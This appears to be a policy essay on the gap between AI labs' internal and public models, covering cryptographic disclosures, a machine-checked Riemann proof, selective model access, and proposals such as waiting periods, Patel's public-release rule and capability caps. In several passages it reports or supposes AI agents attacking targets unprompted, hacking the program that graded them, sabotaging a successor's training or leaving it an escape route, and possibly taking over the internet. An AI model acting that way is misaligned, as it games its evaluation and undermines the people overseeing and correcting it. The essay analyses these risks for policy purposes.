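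The vague warning was still useful because defenders could already apply a remedy without knowing what the weakness was. An organisation that replaces its old encryption with the post-quantum standards is safer whichever of the old methods is broken. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish this switch in several years' time and now aim for the first half of 2027. If there had been no ready remedy, such a vague warning would have given defenders very little to do.

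Even here, the warning came too late for some data, because new encryption can't protect copies made before it was adopted. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

Organisations also struggle to decide how much to spend on a danger they can't assess. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) feared a rushed version of the year 2000 computer upgrades, which companies had years to plan and test. A hospital might shut down its own systems if it replaces its encryption in a rush, or leave patients' records exposed if it waits for details.

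The developers, the government and any companies they briefed had the most notice. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, publicly supported the faster move on the day of the warning. Academic cryptographers mostly kept quiet, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had to keep them secret. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. He would also prefer to hear about such problems from NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

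### The lattice attack, from discovery to advice

Anthropic handled another cryptographic discovery much more openly that week. On 30 November it published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption is safe as long as nobody can efficiently solve certain problems about distances in the grid. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to look for ways of solving these problems.

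On 16 November, Anthropic shared the results with several members of an expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The members had two weeks to study the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day as the results.

The most important result was a new attack for quantum computers on some lattices with a regular internal structure. Ignoring smaller factors, the attack takes a number of steps that grows like

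n^(p(k) × log n).

Here n is the size of each block, k is the number of blocks, and p(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly than an exponential function of n, so making the blocks bigger adds less security than cryptographers had believed.

An attack can have this property and still be useless. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²). When n is 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴. The new attack becomes faster only when n reaches about 1,900.

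The real standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and get extra security by adding blocks, which raises the exponent in the new attack's formula. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of these standards. Anthropic also reported that it found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Valsorda found this somewhat reassuring because it meant AI companies were testing the new standards and this was the best attack they had.

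CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer would need far less power to break the old ones. It also recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods that rely on different kinds of mathematics, and designing systems so engineers can replace a broken method quickly. It expected somebody to improve the attack soon and urged NIST to standardise more alternatives.

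The next day, the security company Trail of Bits published Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), which explained that the results didn't break lattice cryptography and included advice for people who run the affected software. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to adopt those standards faster, starting with the most critical systems, and wanted to reconsider how long the older encryption would remain safe.

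Official advice came 17 days after the first outside experts became involved, without public access to the model. Cryptographers can check a mathematical argument whether a person or an AI produced it. They also had a standards agency to advise and a migration already under way. Few other fields are so well prepared to use a published finding.

However, someone who read only that AI had found an attack on post-quantum encryption could easily have postponed switching to it and stayed with older, weaker methods. The NSA's warning about those older methods followed two days later, and the two reports were easy to confuse. NIST's short statement mentioned Anthropic and the NSA together without explaining that they had reported different problems.

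Publishing a finding also leaves outsiders dependent on the developer to choose the questions. They could study Anthropic's attack but couldn't use the same model to attack a different encryption system. CIRG wants AI companies to publish which systems they tested, what they tried and how much effort they spent, even when an attack failed. With that information, a standards agency could tell a system that had survived months of attempts from one that nobody had examined.

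### The Riemann proof as a public signal

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed far more people what unreleased models could do, but it gave them almost nothing to fix. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many people considered it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with the unreleased "research" version of Claude that Mills described. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general statement.

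He published the proof four days later as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, confirmed that it was correct in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof.

The public learned of this result within days, and it surprised people. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it around 2035. People revised other expectations too. On a prediction market, the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction, but also that the old figure had been too low.

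Anyone could confirm that the model had solved the problem, but hardly anyone could explain how, and mathematicians couldn't learn much from the proof itself. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no explanation in ordinary language. Alpöge said a written version would run to 60,000 pages, after admitting that an earlier figure of over 250,000 was a joke.

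A bank or a school had no obvious way to respond to the proof either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, argued that it should worry everyone because the same methods could make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. He may be right, but his argument doesn't point to any particular precaution for an ordinary institution. The proof is more useful as a reason for governments to prepare for fast progress in general.

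The proof published on 20 November also contained a clue about encryption. In their warning on 2 December, the NSA and the other offices connected AI's success with unsolved mathematics to the security of systems that rely on mathematics. A security manager could have made the same connection 12 days earlier, when the proof came out. That would have been a good reason to list everywhere the company used old encryption, but the proof couldn't show which methods were weak.

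### Who can adapt without using the model

Mozilla's engineers and the cryptographers at CIRG already knew how to handle the kind of problem reported to them. They needed early notice, details and enough staff. As long as they had those, a general release of the model would have done little to help them and might have helped attackers more.

A school is in a different position, because the model doesn't reveal a flaw that someone can report to the school. Teachers have to find out which assignments still show what pupils can do, and this depends on how pupils use AI and how other teachers respond. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A teacher would have learned little from it about which assignments to set next term.

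Employers could learn somewhat more from limited access. A trial in a few accounting firms might show which tasks a model does well and how often somebody has to correct it. It couldn't show what happens to wages or to the training of young accountants when every firm uses the model, since those effects depend on the whole market. Voters can read about a hidden model and form an opinion about how the government should regulate it, but they depend on companies, officials and journalists for nearly everything they know about it. As the Riemann proof showed, news can change expectations very quickly, but it doesn't give people the practice they would get from using a model themselves.

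Selected access also favours organisations that are already powerful. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest technology companies and a giant bank. Their smaller competitors had to wait for Fable 5, and volunteers who maintained software mostly received lists of flaws. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best security tools, but Glasswing had invited only about 200 organisations by June. Those invited can also lose access. After the June launch, Anthropic reported that the US government had used export controls to order a halt to all use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

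Anthropic's choice of partners is easier to defend if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a dentist who uses Windows gets the repair even if they have never heard of Mythos. But if a small local company wrote the dentist's booking software, Glasswing probably does nothing for that software. If Anthropic released Mythos to everyone, the company could use it to search its own code for flaws.

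Criminals could also use a generally released model to look for flaws, and they need to find only one that a company hasn't fixed. Repairs were so slow in 2026 that an unrestricted general release in April would probably have helped attackers more than small defenders, at least at first. This is a good reason to delay general release for some months, but only until criminals can download a model that hacks about as well. After that, the restrictions mainly hold back small companies and volunteers who follow the rules.

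## Proposals to keep public models close to internal ones

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for limits on how AI companies build more capable models. Two days later, Dwarkesh Patel proposed an amendment to Amodei's plan that would also require companies to show each new model to the public. California already has a law about models that developers use only internally, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU has one too.

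### Amodei's waiting period

For years, AI companies have used AI to write code that filters training data and to speed up the calculations on their chips. In the future, a model might build its own successor, which would build the next one, without anybody intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far and wants a law that sets a limit somewhere between these two uses.

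The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, reprinted his proposal in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A company that trained a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could make this period much longer.

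Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The wait begins when it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

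The rule doesn't restrict when a company releases a model. A company could sell the new model on the first day, keep it private for years, or use it internally for anything except improving future models. The release lag therefore stays the same, unless a company sells a model sooner because it can't yet use it for research. The internal-public gap and the public step shrink only as much as progress slows. If a developer with a twelve-month lag improved its models by 12.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index instead of 14, the gap on release day would fall from 14 points to 12.6. The public would still be a year behind and would know no more about the unreleased models than before.

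The slowdown would probably be modest. Lifland estimated it with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In the model, waits of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Waits of 14 days delayed them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and found that Anthropic's shorter wait would delay it by 37 days.

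The delays are short because the company continues its research during the wait with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining. Lifland found that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher.

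A delay of 126 days is about as long as Italy's privacy regulator took to act on ChatGPT, and less than a tenth of the time the EU took to gain its enforcement powers.

### Patel's amendment

Patel likes the waiting period but wants the public to have the model during that time. Under his proposed rule, a company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. He wants the rule to cover the whole industry and hopes it will alert the public and governments and stop the leading company from gathering too much power in private.

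He would let companies take as long as they needed to test a model and build safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons before releasing it. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to build their next model while American companies waited. In his example, Anthropic could have used Claude Mythos for AI research only if Claude Fable had also been in public use.

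Suppose a company needs three months to build a new model with the help of its latest one, and one month to prepare a release. Times in the table are in months after the company finishes model A.

| | No rule | 90-day waiting period | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public gets A | Company decides | Company decides | 1 |
| A starts helping to build B | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Company finishes B | 3 | 6 | 7 |
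| Public gets B | Company decides | Company decides | 8 |
| B starts helping to build C | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Company finishes C | 6 | 12 | 14 |

The table exaggerates the slowdown, since a real company would keep working with older models during each wait, but it shows how the two rules differ. With a waiting period alone, the company could keep A and B secret and then release C, so the public would get three models' worth of progress at once. Under Patel's rule, the public would have had A for 13 months and B for six by the time the company finished C.

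The time from one model to the next also changes, from

building time + waiting period

to

building time + release lag + waiting period.

Under Patel's rule, a long release lag would slow a company's own research. If the company kept a model private for a year, it couldn't use the model to build a successor for about 15 months. The rule would remove much of what a company can now gain by keeping its best model to itself.

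A rule that companies may use only publicly released models to help build new ones would prevent a chain of hidden models, each built with the help of the one before. Such a chain is probably how the largest gap between public and internal models would arise. The rule wouldn't close the gap completely, because a company could still have a finished model for some time before the public did. A company could also build two models in a row with the help of an older public one and release only the second, so the rule doesn't directly limit how much public models improve from one release to the next.

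### Is a model too dangerous for the public too dangerous to build its successor?

Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel answers that such a model must then be even more dangerous to use for building its successor. He compares a company that withholds a model but uses it this way to someone who won't take a pit bull to the park but leaves it at home with a baby.

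He argues that the problems a developer must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. If the developer's monitoring can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the developer can't rely on it to catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data or leaving that model a way to escape. The next model will also be able to do everything the current one can, and more.

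Releasing a model to the public and using it internally pose some of the same problems, but not all. A public model has millions of users, some of whom will try a forbidden request in hundreds of different wordings, and even a model with no bad intentions could comply with one of them. Inside the company, the users are employees, few of whom are trying to make a weapon, so a model that is unsafe to release may still be safe to use internally.

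A developer could fix one of the two dangers without fixing the other, and Anthropic treated them separately in 2026. It paused general releases because of misuse, and it limited one model's internal use until it had better monitoring.

The best argument for Patel's position is that misbehaviour by models inside a company is less visible than misuse by outsiders, and possibly more dangerous. Amodei recounts in his September essay that the agents in the Hugging Face attack went after their targets without being asked, and also tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet. Better misuse classifiers would not have prevented the attack, because no outsider was misusing the models.

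Patel's argument works well against a company that withholds a model because it can't control or monitor it, as several employees described to Mills. It works badly if the company trusts the model but can't stop a determined stranger from getting a recipe for a pathogen out of it. His rule would then prevent even a well-behaved model from being used for AI research inside the company until the company's classifiers improved. Someone who wants AI to slow down anyway might welcome that delay, but it doesn't follow from the comparison with the dog.

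Amodei wants governments to be able to block commercial releases that pose an unacceptable risk. If the rule were also in place, blocking a model's release would automatically keep it out of AI research too.

### What 90 quiet days would show

AdamYedidia was largely persuaded by Patel's essay but still doubted that a trouble-free public trial would show much about whether a model could safely build its successor. People mostly ask a public model for help with their own work. They don't give it control of a training run, so a model inclined to sabotage one would have no opportunity. Patel's exception makes this worse, because if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, the trial leaves out the activity that matters most.

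By the equation Gans used for learning about harm, a trial without incident might be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage its successor, and that 90 days of public use would expose such a model one time in ten. After a trial without incident, the chance of sabotage falls only to about 18%. If public use would expose such a model half the time, the chance falls to 11%.

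Patel could reply that a bad trial would still be very informative, and that outsiders find problems the company's staff never thought to test for. That seems right, but it means the trial should supplement internal testing rather than replace it. The objection also matters much less for societal adaptation, because a school can use the 90 days to learn how a model affects its homework assignments even if nobody learns anything about sabotage.

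### Weakened versions

A developer could obey Patel's rule by releasing a much worse version of its model. Patel already allows the public version to have safeguards and to refuse to do AI research, so it would never be identical to the internal one. A company might go further and release a smaller copy, or charge so much that few people used it.

Even an identical model can be far less useful to the public than to the laboratory that built it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory, which uses 31 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), with the roughly 3 million tokens that someone on a $200-a-month plan could use in the same time. Customers could pay for more, but most people would judge the model by what it does with about a tenth of the tokens.

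A regulator could deal with the crudest evasions by requiring the public and internal versions to come from the same trained model and to score about equally on tasks that the safeguards don't cover. It would need people inside the company to check compliance. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has already given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company do something similar. The rule would have little effect unless the regulator also defined public use, perhaps by setting a minimum number of customers and a maximum price.

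### Rivals and other countries

Public release lets rivals distil the new model, and even if it refuses to do AI research, they can still copy its other skills. The developer also loses exclusive use of the model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", in a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). Astra made his team so productive that they moved some plans forward by six months.

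No company would want to give up that advantage alone. But if the rule covered every American developer, each would lose roughly as much, and none could use a copied model for research sooner than the rules allowed it to use its own.

One objection is that Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This answers the objection well for a waiting period, but only partly for Patel's rule, which would give Chinese companies a weaker American model but might give it to them sooner.

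Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US could slow down for a while and still recover. He thinks the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. In his view, as AI takes over more research, having more chips will be like having more researchers. He also considers several ways this could go wrong. For example, China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or export controls might fail.

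The American advantage in computing leaves room for a short domestic rule, but a long one would risk the American lead. In July, the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, by AISI's measure. A domestic rule that set American companies back four months could use up most of that lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

### OpenAI's moving limit

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's would limit how soon a company can use it. Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that people were already debating in early October, at an annual AI conference in Berkeley called The Curve, whether to cap how smart a language model may be.

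In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed that a company be required to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing a capability threshold. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

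The statement suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's scores.

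Developers can't easily manipulate perplexity by making the model refuse questions, but perplexity captures only part of what society has to adapt to. Two models with the same perplexity could have very different effects on a school, for example. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions made it far more useful, but had little to do with predicting text better.

The proposal still lacks most of the details it would need to work as a rule. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called OpenAI's text a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

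A firm limit could, however, greatly narrow the gap between internal and public models. If a company had to stop at a threshold but kept releasing models on its usual schedule, public models would catch up in small steps. With a constant release lag of twelve months, they would reach the threshold a year after the internal models did. But neither principle requires the company to keep releasing. It could stop at the threshold without releasing its latest model, persuade the auditors that its safeguards were sufficient, and go past the threshold before the public had seen that model.

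Auditors might also be too easy to persuade. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises any plan that lets a company continue once it has argued convincingly that a model is safe. He says nobody yet knows how to make a sound argument of that kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decisions would rest on confusing, disputed judgements made under heavy pressure to continue. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Amodei is more favourable to the approach, and prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards to limiting the computing power that companies use for research.

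### Telling regulators about internal models

A government can also learn about internal models by making developers report on them. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

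These reports don't slow a developer down or shorten its release lag. Officials could learn from them that a large jump in the capability of public models was coming, but the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so a hospital or a school district can't read them. The reports also concern disasters, such as a model that escapes control or helps to kill more than 50 people, so a developer could report everything required without mentioning that its new model could do an accountant's job.

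Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which could include a company that uses one internally. It also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, even if the company is elsewhere. But it exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market.

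An AI company could claim both exemptions for a model it used only to build other models. The claim would be weaker if the same model also handled the company's legal work, or if the company planned to sell it later. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of large-scale risk, so regulators have at least a reason to ask about it.

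California's duty might not last, because the framework that House members proposed in June would override state AI laws for three years. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees when it comes to rules on frontier models, but would let federal law override states on ordinary matters such as content labels and deepfakes.

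Reports would help society adapt much more if developers published part of them. A company could give its best internal model's scores, and the date it first reached them, without revealing how it built the model or how to misuse it. Outsiders could then calculate how far public models lag behind internal ones, in both time and capability, instead of guessing from leaks and launch dates.

### The case for a longer slowdown

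In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wanted time for the public to deliberate about how society should use AI. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period wouldn't provide that time. If the delay in reaching those levels grew in proportion to the waiting period, one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months.

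Some of his critics would limit computing power instead. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, and that they disclose how they use their chips so that an independent auditor can check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They think even that is not enough, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

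A cap could also narrow the gap between internal and public models. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would then have plenty of chips to offer a new model to the public, which would remove one of the main reasons to keep it private.

In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and thought a combination would be best. They also distinguished waiting periods that apply only inside a company from those that also apply to customers. This difference is crucial for adaptation, because if the public has to wait as long as the company's researchers, it gets no advance notice.

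Lifland supports Amodei's waiting period but would make it longer. Unlike Amodei, he thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US would need an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

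Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work can solve most of the safety problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, and Mowshowitz thinks they will also copy its race to build superintelligence.

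Lifland and Mowshowitz worry mainly about losing control of AI, but their view of the timing fits how institutions responded to ChatGPT. A parliament would need a slowdown of several years to see a new capability, pass a law and start enforcing it before the next large advance. No American rule could slow the rest of the world for that long. An international agreement might, but if it covered only training and research, companies could spend those years using models internally without releasing them to the public. The negotiators would have to add something like Patel's requirement to turn the extra time into notice time.
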